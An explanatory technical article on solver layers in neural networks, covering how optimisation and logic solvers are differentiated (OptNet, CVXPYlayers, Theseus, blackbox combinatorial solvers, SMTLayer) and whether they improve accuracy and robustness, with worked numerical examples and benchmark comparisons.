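# Solver layers in neural networks: how they enforce constraints, and whether they improve accuracy and robustness

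## What is a solver layer, and what is it for?

A solver layer is a part of a neural network that uses a solver to compute its output. A solver is a program that takes a problem written as formulas or inequalities and searches for an answer that satisfies them. A person has usually written the solver's rules beforehand, though some solver layers learn them from examples, as the rest of the network does. Researchers build these hybrids mostly for problems that mix perception with reasoning, like completing a Sudoku from a picture of the board or finding the shortest route on an image of a map. The wider field is called neurosymbolic learning.

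### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel brightnesses and passes it through a series of layers. An ordinary layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

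Training measures error with the loss, a single number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer, or label. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. For example, a network with one parameter, w, might multiply its input by w and use the squared difference between output and label as its loss. With w = 0.5, an input of 2 and a label of 3, the output is 1 and the loss is 4. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising w a little lowers the loss. A training step subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from w. If that fraction is a tenth, w rises to 1.3, the output becomes 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.16.

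Real networks do this for all their parameters at once. The forward pass runs from the input to the loss and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying rates of change until every parameter has its entry in the gradient. This procedure is called backpropagation. According to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025), the computation it requires grows roughly in line with that of the forward pass, however many parameters there are.

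A network with a solver inside it therefore needs a way to compute the solver's answer and a way to send corrections back to the earlier layers. The solver already does the first, but the second is harder. A yes-or-no answer stays the same under small changes of input until it flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the earlier layers can't learn from it.

### Constraints and the programs that solve them

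A constraint is a formula or inequality that the network's symbols or outputs must satisfy, such as "the two digits add up to the answer" or "this power line carries no more than its limit". Different constraints require different solvers.

Convex optimisation means minimising a bowl-shaped function over a region without dents or holes. Any point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is also lowest overall, so these problems are comparatively easy to solve. Integer programming also minimises a function under inequalities, but some or all of the variables must be whole numbers, which makes the search far harder in the worst case.

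SAT (Boolean satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "a and not b" is true when a is true and b is false, but no choice makes "a and not a" true. No known algorithm is fast on every SAT problem, although modern solvers can solve many large ones. MaxSAT is the problem of finding the choice that satisfies the most clauses, or the clauses with the greatest total weight. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) extends SAT to formulas about numbers, strings and other data, so a formula can include a + b = y directly. MaxSMT is the weighted version of SMT.

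When the conditions cannot all be true, many of these solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is already contradictory. Given the rule of addition, the conditions "the first digit is 4", "the second digit is 7" and "the sum is 12" form such a core.

### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small task that recurs throughout this literature, along with a programming language of the same name that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. The task uses pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each pair is labelled only with the sum of its digits. For example, an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 have the label 8, and the data don't indicate which image shows which digit. The programmer supplies the rule of addition in one line of code.

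The network only has to learn the grounding, which is the mapping from raw images to symbols, here the digits 0 to 9. It learns this indirectly, because each label gives only the sum of two digits. A label of 8 fits nine ordered pairs, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and only the sums 0 and 18 determine both digits.

For comparison, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a plain network that received the two images joined together and chose among the 19 possible sums. It learned much more slowly than the version with the rule and scored lower on unseen pairs. A better-designed plain network, which applied the same image-reading layers to each digit separately, narrowed the gap without closing it. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the longer version of the work, attributes the difference to the plain network having to handle 100 combinations of digits, while the other only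 has to tell ten digits apart. The comparison is deliberately uneven, because it tests the benefit of building in the rules of arithmetic. With those rules built in, a small change to the program let a digit reader trained on single digits add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because reading errors accumulate. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, have since extended digit arithmetic to sums of 1,024 digits.

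DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities. *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* instead gives the same task to an SMT solver inside a layer called SMTLayer. In the paper's illustration, the network turns a pair of images into ten numbers, and the layer converts each positive number to 1 and the rest to 0. Suppose the result is 0010000111. The first five bits are 4 in binary and the last five are 7. The solver substitutes both values into the formula a + b = y and returns 01011, which is 11.

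### Three ways to use a rule

In digit addition, the network identifies the digits and the solver adds them, both during training and afterwards. This guarantees that the answer is the sum of the digits the network identified, but the answer can still be wrong if the network misreads one. For example, if it reads the 4 in 4 + 7 as a 9, the solver returns 16 instead of 11.

An enforcement layer only corrects an answer that the network has already produced, moving it where necessary to one that satisfies the constraints. Konathala and colleagues give the example of software that recommends combinations of medicines and must never pair two that are dangerous together. One such pair makes the whole recommendation worthless, however good the software is on average. Electricity grids pose a similar problem, with numbers instead of categories. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural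 Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) tests a network that proposes how much each power station on a standard model grid should generate, subject to 372 constraints on the flow through the grid's lines. For curved constraints like these, the guarantee is weaker than in the medicines case. The correction shrinks violations towards zero over repeated steps, and the proof that it does so assumes mathematical conditions that the grid problem may not meet.

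An engineer can also train an ordinary network and correct its outputs only after training. This approach, called repair, satisfies the constraints as well as an enforcement layer does. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that the corrected outputs may be worse than necessary because the network didn't adapt to the correction during training. *Pinet* (2025) supports this with a test on one small benchmark. Two networks used the same correction step after training, but the one that had also trained with it came about ten times closer to the best achievable objective value.

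The third use of a rule leaves the network's structure alone and changes the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (size of the violation)

The designer picks the number λ, which sets how heavily a broken constraint counts. Manhaeve and colleagues trace several versions of this idea, some of which measure the violation with fuzzy logic and others with probabilities. A penalty is easy to add and adds no computation after training. But because it only discourages violations on the training examples, a later input can still produce a forbidden output, as Goertzen and colleagues note.

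In one example, *ENFORCE* (2025) trains a network to fit a curve that must stay between two bounds. With λ = 1, the penalty removed all violations of the lower bound on 300 test points and reduced those of the upper bound to 4%. It also lowered the fitting error from 7.84% to 6.86%. That would be good enough for many purposes. If 4% is too much, the designer can try another λ, which may not work, or add an enforcement layer, which made the network about 100 times slower at inference in this example.

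Wang and colleagues give a starker comparison on Sudoku puzzles presented as text. A method that used the rules only during training solved 28.0% of them. SATNet, a solver layer that learns the rules and also applies them when solving a puzzle, solved 98.3%. Both figures come from the original papers, so the systems differ in other ways too, but minor differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

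*Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) argues that a network with a solver attached never learns to solve constraint problems on its own. That is true, but how much it matters depends on the purpose. A grid operator, for example, needs a schedule that respects the grid's limits, whether the network or the solver did the reasoning.

### What people hope to gain

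The usual case for solver layers rests on four claims, each of which needs testing. A network that is given the rule should need less data, because it doesn't have to learn the rule from examples. Its outputs should always be consistent with the rule. Its intermediate symbols should be readable, so a person can check the bits 00100 against the picture. It should also be more robust, in some sense.

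Wang and colleagues report that models with a solver layer need less training data, have more readable symbols and show one kind of robustness. The symbols are readable if training finds the intended ones, which the labels alone do not ensure. *Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, called the models "robust to certain types of covariate shift", while the conference paper uses the milder phrase "consistent performance". Neither version lists resistance to a deliberate attacker as a benefit. The hope for such resistance rests on a separate argument, that rules might expose a manipulated reading because it contradicts the others. The layer also slows training. In the preprint's digit-addition runs, one pass through the training data took about 75 seconds with the solver and 7 without.

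A rule's usefulness depends on how far it determines the right output. Addition determines it completely, since two digits have exactly one sum. Many real rules are partial specifications, which exclude some outputs without determining the right one. Konathala and colleagues use a toy case in which every shape that is big or yellow must be a circle. A small red shape may then be a circle, a square or a triangle, and the rule doesn't determine which. Similarly, a list of dangerous drug pairs excludes bad prescriptions but doesn't determine which of the others would help the patient. Wang and colleagues concentrated on rules with a unique answer and left the more general setting to future work, so their results provide little evidence about partial specifications.

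Constraints can also allow more than one grounding, or mapping from network outputs to symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a given set of constraints allows only one.

### What "robust" can mean

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs between training and use, while the rule linking input to answer stays the same. It can happen without an attacker. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained only on pairs of equal digits, such as 3 and 3 or 7 and 7, and then tested on all pairs. Every sum in that training set is even, so a plain network gets no examples of odd sums. If a network has learned to read single digits and a solver adds them, the system should still work on all pairs, because each image resembles those in the training set. The solver's correct arithmetic would not help if the handwriting changed instead.

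An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make a vision system misread road signs. An attacker who has the network's parameters can use gradients as the trainer does, but keep the parameters fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss.

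An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the network learns to give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in an image. The network can behave normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

Surviving a known attack is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can design a new one to get past the defence. Vassilev and colleagues mention one team that defeated 13 published defences this way. Certified robustness is a stronger standard that requires a proof that no change to a given input within a stated size alters the answer. Randomised smoothing obtains such proofs by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most frequent answer, though it typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification analyses the network itself,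 in some cases with the same SMT solvers that can serve as layers, but it is difficult to apply to large networks and supports only certain operations.

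## How does a training signal pass back through an optimisation solver?

In the backward pass, a solver layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and must return the gradient with respect to its input. Usually no formula gives the output directly from the input, and the solver may take many steps to find it.

One method, called unrolling, is to record every step of the solver's search and backpropagate through all of them. Implicit differentiation calculates how the answer changes without using the search steps, by differentiating the equations that the correct answer must satisfy. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes unrolling as differentiating the path an algorithm takes, and implicit differentiation as differentiating the conditions that hold where the path ends. Those conditions are the same whichever solver found the answer,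 so engineers can choose which solver to use.

### Differentiating the conditions for an optimum

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer whose output is the solution of a quadratic programme, which means minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints:

minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Here z is the list of unknowns, and its best value is the layer's output. The matrix Q sets the curvature of the function, and the list q sets its linear term. A and b define the equalities, and G and h define the inequalities. Any of these six can come from earlier layers or be parameters that the layer learns.

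For example, when the earlier layers output the point p = (0.8, 0.7) but the two final outputs may sum to at most 1, the solver layer replaces p with its projection, the nearest allowed point. Finding that point is a quadratic programme in which Q is the identity matrix, q is −p, and the only constraint is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.

The equations to differentiate are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which for a convex problem like this one hold at the optimum and nowhere else. They give every constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint pushes on the solution. With ν for the equalities and μ for the inequalities, they are:

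Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀμ = 0

Az = b

μᵢ × (Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i

together with Gz ≤ h and μ ≥ 0. The first line means that the pull of the objective and the push of the constraints cancel out. According to the third, an inequality that pushes on the solution must hold with exact equality, in which case it is active. An inequality with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

In the example, the proposal adds up to 1.5, so the constraint is active. The conditions become z₁ − 0.8 + μ = 0, z₂ − 0.7 + μ = 0 and z₁ + z₂ = 1. Their solution is μ = 0.25 and z = (0.55, 0.45).

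Now suppose the proposal changes by a tiny amount dp. The solution and the multiplier must change too, by dz and dμ, so that the conditions still hold:

dz₁ + dμ = dp₁

dz₂ + dμ = dp₂

dz₁ + dz₂ = 0

Solving these linear equations gives dz₁ = 0.5dp₁ − 0.5dp₂ and dz₂ = −0.5dp₁ + 0.5dp₂. The coefficients form the derivative matrix of the projection, [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. For instance, raising the first coordinate of the proposal by 0.02 moves the output to (0.56, 0.44).

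The general case works the same way. When only q changes, differentiating the KKT conditions gives:

Q dz + Gᵀdμ + Aᵀdν = −dq

D(μ)G dz + D(Gz − h) dμ = 0

A dz = 0

where D(·) stands for a matrix with the given list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changes in the other five quantities only add terms on the right-hand side.

Backpropagation needs only the product of the derivative matrix and the incoming gradient. Amos and Kolter therefore put the incoming gradient on the right-hand side of the transposed system and solve it once. Products of the solution with z and the multipliers then give the gradients for all six quantities. For an incoming gradient of (1, 0), the gradient for the proposal in the example is (0.5, −0.5).

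The derivative exists for almost every input, provided that Q curves upwards in every direction and no equality constraint is implied by the others. One exception in the example is a proposal exactly on the boundary, where the constraint starts to affect the output. The output has a kink there, just as a ReLU has a kink at zero.

### From quadratic programmes to other continuous problems

OptNet required users to put their problem into one rigid form by hand. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed most of that work and extended the method to convex programmes in general. Its software, CVXPYlayers, accepts problems written in CVXPY, a Python modelling language in which constraints are written much as they are on paper. It translates the problem into a cone programme, a standard form that can express any convex problem, then solves it and translates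 the answer back. Both translations are linear apart from constant terms, so their derivatives are fixed matrices and only the solver needs implicit differentiation.

The software has a set of grammar rules that limit how parameters may enter the problem. A product of two parameters breaks the rules, for example, but the user can usually rewrite it with an extra variable and an extra constraint. At points where the derivative doesn't exist, the linear system may have no solution, so the software returns a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as a heuristic. This lets training continue, but without a true gradient at those points.

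Many problems in robotics and computer vision aren't convex. For example, a robot that estimates its past positions from noisy measurements of its movements minimises a sum of squared errors, and each error is a nonlinear function of those positions. *Theseus* (Pineda, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents a general-purpose layer for such nonlinear least-squares problems. The solver replaces each error with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting linear system, updates the guess and repeats. At a minimum the gradient of the sum is zero, and Theseus differentiates this condition instead of the KKT conditions. In an example from Meta AI's *Introducing Theseus, a library for encoding domain knowledge* (2022), the layer contains a known model of a robot's body and movements, and the rest of the network learns the robot's goal from images or instructions.

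Theseus also supports unrolling, so Pineda and colleagues compared it with implicit differentiation on one task, using images from a touch sensor to track an object pushed by a robot hand. As they allowed the solver more steps, unrolling's memory use rose from about 34 to 262 megabytes. Implicit differentiation used about 28 megabytes throughout and reached the lowest error on held-out data. They caution that the ranking on error probably depends on the application, whereas the difference in memory follows from how the methods work. Theseus treats constraints as weighted penalties inside the sum, so its answers may break them.

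The 2017 derivation is still in use. *From Accounting to Coordination* (2026) writes out the same linear system for a layer that helps schedule the electricity, computing and water use of data centres. *Residual-Controlled Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Differentiable Solver Layers* (2026) names implicit differentiation and unrolling as the two main methods, and uses unrolling because it tunes the solver's individual steps.

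The biggest change has been in the hardware. Networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), but for years CVXPYlayers could compute its derivatives only on the central processor (CPU), so data had to move between the two in every training step. Healey, Nobel and Boyd (2025), in *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program*, worked out the derivatives for cone programmes with a quadratic objective and released code, diffqcp, that runs on a GPU. Version 1.0 of CVXPYlayers can also use GPUs, through the solvers CuClarabel and Moreau, according to CVXPYlayers' *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU*. CuClarabel, introduced in *GPU-accelerated Quadratic Conic Solvers*, is a GPU version of an existing solver. CVXPY's *Related Projects* lists Moreau as a commercial product.

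### When a correct gradient is zero

An exact derivative is not always useful. In the projection example, an incoming gradient of (1, 1) becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both coordinates, so the earlier layers receive no training signal. The projection keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the boundary, and (1, 1) is at right angles to it.

Sometimes no signal should pass back through the solver. An incoming gradient of (−1, −1) means the loss would fall if both outputs grew, but the constraint forbids that, so there is nothing to correct.

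With (1, 1), the loss would fall if both outputs shrank, say to (0.4, 0.3), which the constraint allows. But the proposal lies well outside the allowed region, so lowering it slightly, to (0.79, 0.69), leaves the output at (0.55, 0.45). Both coordinates would have to drop by more than 0.25 before the output moved inwards, and a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. If every training example is in this position, training stops at a poor answer even though the constraint allows a better one.

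The signal does reach the constraint. If the limit of 1 is a learned parameter, OptNet's formulas give it a gradient of 1, because raising the limit by 0.02 raises each output by 0.01 and the loss by 0.02. Training would then lower the limit and leave the proposal unchanged.

*You Shall Pass* (Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt, 2023) proved that this happens in convex problems generally. Engineers already knew that linear programmes have zero gradients, but many thought curved problems were safe. For a projection, the derivative is 0 in every direction that the active constraints block and 1 in all the others. Each additional active constraint normally blocks one more direction. If the example also had the rule z₁ ≤ 0.4, the nearest allowed point would be the corner (0.4, 0.6), where both constraints are active. No small change to the proposal would then move the output, so every incoming gradient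 would become zero.

Veviurko and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged, but compute the gradient as if the allowed region were a ball that touches the output. The ball has no corners, so the gradient loses only its component along the line from the output to the proposal. At the corner in the example, an incoming gradient of (1, 1) becomes roughly (−0.18, 0.71). A training step then lowers the second coordinate of the proposal, and once that coordinate drops below 0.6, the output leaves the corner and the loss falls. They prove that a small enough step never makes the result worse.

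The ball can't help with the original example, where only one direction was blocked in the first place. For that case they borrow a penalty from earlier work:

penalty = α × (distance from proposal to output)²

It draws the proposal back towards the allowed region, so that the output can eventually move inside. The designer has to choose α.

Veviurko and colleagues tested the method on investment problems, in which a network predicts the unknown quantities and a solver then picks the portfolio. With exact derivatives, the gradient shrank quickly during training, as the theorem predicts. On a version with a strongly curved objective, which they invented for the test, they measured regret, the scaled shortfall from the best possible decision. Regret was 0.834 with exact differentiation of the true problem, 0.506 when they replaced the internal problem with a plain projection, and 0.438 when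 they also added the remedy for lost gradients. The last improvement is the clearest evidence that losing the gradient does harm, because both methods make their decisions by the same projection, but it is the smaller of the two.

### Solvers that choose among discrete answers

A combinatorial solver picks one answer from a finite list, such as the shortest route through a map. Small changes in the costs rarely alter its choice, so its gradient is nearly always zero.

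Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, get a useful signal by running the solver a second time. Let w be the list of costs that the network predicts, y the solver's answer as a list of 0s and 1s, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The backward pass has three steps:

1. Shift the costs to w′ = w + λg.
2. Solve again with w′, which gives a second answer y′.
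3. Return (y′ − y)/λ as the gradient with respect to w.

The number λ is a setting that the designer chooses, and has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ in a training loss.

Suppose there are two paths, A and B, and the network predicts costs of 2 and 3. The solver picks the lower-cost path, A, so y = (1, 0). The correct path is B, so the label is (0, 1). The loss is the Hamming distance, the number of places where y and the label differ, which is 2 here. Its gradient with respect to y is (1, −1), because selecting A adds an error and selecting B removes one.

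With λ = 1, the shifted costs are 3 for A and 2 for B. The solver now picks B, so y′ = (0, 1) and the returned gradient is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Training subtracts a fraction of this gradient, which makes the needed correction by raising the cost of A and lowering that of B. The gradient becomes zero as soon as B is even slightly cheaper than A, because both solves then return B.

The size of λ determines whether there is any signal. With λ = 0.25, the shifted costs are 2.25 and 2.75, the solver still picks A, and the gradient is zero. With λ = 10, the solver picks B, but the gradient shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1).

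The method differentiates a smoothed version of the loss. The true loss jumps from 0 to 2 at the point where A becomes cheaper than B. The smoothed loss rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 as the cost gap in favour of A grows from 0 to 2λ, and is flat on either side. A larger λ widens the sloped section, so more wrong answers produce a training signal, but the smoothed loss then differs from the true one over a larger range. As λ approaches zero, the gradient approaches that of the true loss, which is zero everywhere except at the jump and so gives no training signal. Vlastelica and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the shift about as large as the costs, which would be around 2.5 here. They used λ values of about 10 to 20 in their experiments and found that the exact choice mattered little.

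The method requires the total cost to be linear, meaning the sum of the costs of the selected parts. Shifting the costs then has the same effect as adding λ times the loss (or its linear approximation) to the objective, and an unmodified solver can handle the new problem. The constraints can take any form because the solver handles them internally, but the method returns gradients only for the costs, so it cannot learn the constraints. It also cannot pass a signal through a plain logic solver, which has no costs to shift. The mathematical guarantees assume that the solver finds the true optimum, so they are weaker for the approximate solvers common in practice.

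In the main test, the network took images of terrain from the computer game Warcraft II and predicted a cost for each tile. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, then computed the route from corner to corner. The 10,000 training labels showed the best route but not the tile costs. On new maps, the system found a lowest-cost route 96.0% of the time for grids of 12 by 12 tiles and 94.0% for 30 by 30, which is good evidence that the gradient can train a network. ResNet18, an ordinary image network, fitted the training maps about as well but scored only 23.0% and 0.0% on new ones. This comparison is weak evidence that a solver beats a well-designed alternative, because Vlastelica and colleagues included ResNet18 as a sanity check, and it had to learn route-finding from pictures without any algorithm.

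In a second test, the network turned each national flag into a location on a globe, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, computed the shortest round trip through the capitals. The labels contained only the correct trips. The system got the whole trip right on 96.7% of new sets of 40 countries, and the locations it had learned for a group of capitals in southeast Asia and Australia matched the real ones.

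### What the layers cost to run

OptNet does nearly all its work in the forward pass. The slowest step is factorising a large matrix, which means splitting it into simpler ones that make the linear system easy to solve. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. The backward pass needs essentially the same matrix, so it can reuse the factors, and its time grows only with the square. Amos and Kolter therefore say that computing the gradients adds almost no computing time. In 2017 they put the practical limit for the forward pass at about 1,000 variables, and lower for real-time use.

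Later layers are much faster. One example is the layer for investment problems timed in *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026). The tests below used different problems and machines, so only the two times within each row are comparable.

| Source | Task | Time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amos and Kolter | Solving 128 quadratic programmes with 100 variables each | 0.18 s on a GPU | 4.7 s for Gurobi on a CPU |
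| *Pinet* | Training a small network with a projection layer | 4 s on a GPU | About 10 minutes for CVXPYlayers on a CPU |
| Healey and colleagues | One training step through a large cone programme | 44.20 s with a GPU | 96.86 s for older software on a CPU |
| *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* | Solving and differentiating a quadratic programme with n = 1,000 | 16.0 ms on a GPU | 474 ms for CVXPYLayers |

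The GPU accounts for only part of these gains. On a CPU, Pinet's layer needed 28 seconds, about a twentieth of the time CVXPYlayers took. The investment layer's CPU version was 23 to 26 times faster on problems with n = 5,000. Much of the difference arises because CVXPYlayers, as a general-purpose tool, translates the problem again at every call, while a specialised layer prepares it once.

Solving a large linear system for the gradient can run out of memory before it becomes too slow. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids that system by solving a second optimisation problem, much as Vlastelica and colleagues do for discrete answers. Its layer, FFOLayer, adds a small multiple δ of the incoming gradient to the objective, treats the active constraints as equalities, solves again and divides the change in the answer by −δ. In the projection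 example, with an incoming gradient of (1, 0) and δ = 0.01, the second answer is (0.545, 0.455). The output has moved by (−0.005, 0.005), and dividing by −0.01 gives (0.5, −0.5), the same gradient that OptNet's equations produce. The multiple δ should be small because a continuous solution responds to small changes, whereas the λ used by Vlastelica and colleagues must be large enough to change a discrete choice.

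FFOLayer trained about as well as layers with exact gradients on three tasks, including learning the rules of Sudoku. In one of the tests, CVXPYlayers ran out of memory at 1,000 variables, but FFOLayer did not. OptNet's solver had a faster backward pass on quadratic programmes because it reuses factors from the forward pass. The second solve also has the same problem with blocked directions. In the projection example, both solves return (0.55, 0.45) for an incoming gradient of (1, 1), so the difference is zero.

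For discrete problems, the backward pass requires one more call to the solver, so the time it takes depends on how hard the problem is. Shortest-path problems, for example, are easy to solve. All the models that Vlastelica and colleagues trained took under two hours on a machine with one GPU and at most 24 CPU cores, and the solver took most of that time only for large travelling salesman problems.

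## How does a logic solver tell the network what to correct?

A logic solver has no costs to shift, so Vlastelica and colleagues' method doesn't work on it. SMTLayer, which Wang and colleagues built around an SMT solver, gets its training signal from contradictions instead. In the backward pass, it fills in the correct answer and runs the solver again to find which of the network's outputs conflict with that answer. It then gives those outputs a gradient towards the opposite value.

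The layer has no parameters of its own. The designer writes a formula φ(z, y), where z is the list of symbols from the network and y is the answer. Both must consist of true and false values, but the rest of the formula can use anything the solver supports.

### The forward pass

Each number from the network is called a logit. Its sign is read as true or false, as in the earlier example of 4 + 7, and its size shows how confident the network is. The solver works out the answer, y, from these readings, and the layer outputs 1 for each true bit of y and −1 for each false one.

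In digit addition, some answer always fits the readings, but in other tasks the readings can contradict the rules. Wang and colleagues also tested the layer on pictures of equations of the form ax + b = c, where the network reads a, b and c and the solver finds x. If the network read 2x + 3 = 8, for example, the solver would find no whole-number solution.

The plain SMT version of the forward pass then outputs only zeros, which stand for neither true nor false. The MaxSMT version uses softmax to compute a weight for each reading from the logits, then keeps the set of readings with the greatest total weight that still allows a solution. If the last bit of the 3 has the lowest weight, that bit flips, the 3 becomes a 2, and 2x + 2 = 8 gives x = 3. That answer is wrong if the picture actually shows 5x + 3 = 8, where x = 1. Wang and colleagues measured SMTLayer's test accuracy with the MaxSMT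 version, so a contradictory reading still produced an answer.

### Recovering the correct answer

The layer doesn't receive the label in the backward pass, only the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for true-or-false outputs. For one bit, its gradient is:

σ(output) − label

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the label is 0 or 1. The gradient is therefore negative when the label is 1 and positive when the label is 0, so its signs give the correct answer.

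In a hypothetical example, two images show digits that add up to 9, but the network reads them as 3 (0011) and 5 (0101). The solver returns 8 (01000), while the label is 9 (01001). The layer's output is (−1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and the gradient is about (0.27, −0.27, 0.27, 0.27, −0.73). Replacing each negative number in the gradient with 1 and each positive number with 0 gives the label, 01001.

This works because the layer is at the end of the network, where Wang and colleagues expect people to use it. If more layers followed, each sign would show only how to improve one bit while the others stayed the same, and the improved bits might not form a correct answer together.

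When the solver's answer matches the label, the layer treats the current readings as correct and returns a gradient that makes the network more confident in them. Otherwise, it has to find which readings are wrong. Wang and colleagues give two methods for this.

### Finding the misreadings

With the correct sum filled in, the formula in the example becomes a + b = 9, which rules out reading the digits as 3 and 5. The MaxSMT method treats the eight bits as optional conditions, weighted by confidence. It keeps the set of bits with the greatest total weight compatible with a sum of 9 and flips the other bits.

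Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and two of them differ from the network's reading by only two bits. To get 3 and 6, the solver must flip the last two bits of the 5. To get 2 and 7, it must flip the last bit of the 3 and the second-last bit of the 5. The second-last bit of the 5 changes either way, so the choice between these pairs depends on whether the network is less confident in the last bit of the 3 or the last bit of the 5. If the network had very low confidence in the last three bits of the 3, the solver could also choose 4 and 5.

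The other method looks for an unsatisfiable core, which here is a set of readings that are enough by themselves to contradict the correct answer. The last bits of the two digits form such a core, because both are read as 1. That makes both digits odd and their sum even, but the correct sum, 9, is odd. The layer therefore pushes both bits towards 0. It gives the other six bits a gradient of zero, because being outside the core isn't evidence that they are right or wrong.

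The table shows both gradients for one set of made-up logits. Training lowers logits with positive gradients and raises those with negative gradients.

| Bit | Logit | Reading | Gradient with MaxSMT | Gradient with the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit, 1st bit | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| First digit, 2nd bit | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| First digit, 3rd bit | 2 | 1 | −0.12 | 0 |
| First digit, 4th bit | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
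| Second digit, 1st bit | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Second digit, 2nd bit | 2 | 1 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Second digit, 3rd bit | −2 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Second digit, 4th bit | 2 | 1 | −0.12 | 0.88 |

Here the network's confidence is lowest for the last bit of the 3, so MaxSMT returns 2 and 7. Its gradient pushes two bits towards new values and strengthens the other six. Following this gradient all the way would make the sum correct.

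The same isn't true of the core. Flipping both of its bits would give 2 and 4, which add up to 6, still an even number. Exactly one of the two last bits has to change, so one of the two gradients always points the wrong way. The third bits of the two digits form another core of the same size. An odd sum means that the last bits carry nothing over, so a 1 and a 0 in the third position would put a 1 in the sum where 9 has a 0. Flipping both gives 1 and 7, which add up to 8 instead of 9. The choice between the two cores doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

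In training, however, the logits move in small steps, and the layer looks for a new core each time the example comes up. If the logits in the table moved independently, the last bit of the 3 would change sign first, because its logit starts closer to zero. The network would then read 2 and 5, and the core would shift to the third bits. The core method can thus reach a consistent reading in stages.

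Neither method can identify which of the possible pairs is in the images. If the images show 3 and 6, the MaxSMT gradient in the table pushes the last bit of each digit the wrong way and the other six bits the right way. The core gradient pushes one bit the wrong way and one the right way.

Every reading in a core must be necessary for the contradiction, though the core doesn't have to be the smallest one. Wang and colleagues warn that the layer otherwise gives the unnecessary reading a gradient with the wrong sign. One way to avoid this is to remove one reading at a time and put it back only if the contradiction disappears without it, but this takes many solver calls.

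MaxSMT usually takes more computation because it has to find the best of all the consistent sets. Wang and colleagues found that it gave no advantage in learning on their tasks, and they used cores to train all the SMTLayer models in their main results.

For digit addition, Fredrikson and colleagues first trained the network for three passes through the data with an ordinary layer in place of the solver, then for five passes with the solver. This pretraining may matter because the method's corrections depend on the network's current readings. On a puzzle about which of three suspects is guilty, they report that the optimiser that worked for the other tasks got stuck at poor solutions, so they switched to another.

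### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that training with the MaxSMT backward pass converges to the best available grounding under three conditions:

1. The symbols and the answers are lists of true and false values.
2. The true symbols allow only one answer, and each answer fits exactly one assignment of symbols.
3. The candidate groundings form a convex set whose members have size at most B. The loss is convex and changes at a rate of at most M.

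The theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from randomly chosen examples. After at least M²B²/ε² steps with a suitable step size, the expected loss of the learned grounding is within ε of the lowest in the set. For example, with M = 1, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 steps, and halving ε quadruples it.

The proof relies on the second condition, because if only one assignment fits the correct answer, MaxSMT must return it, however confident the network is in a different one. The network then receives the same gradients as it would from labelled symbols, and a textbook result for convex problems gives the number of steps. But the cases the theorem covers are those where training least needs a solver layer, since an engineer could run the solver once on each label in advance and train the network directly on the resulting symbols.

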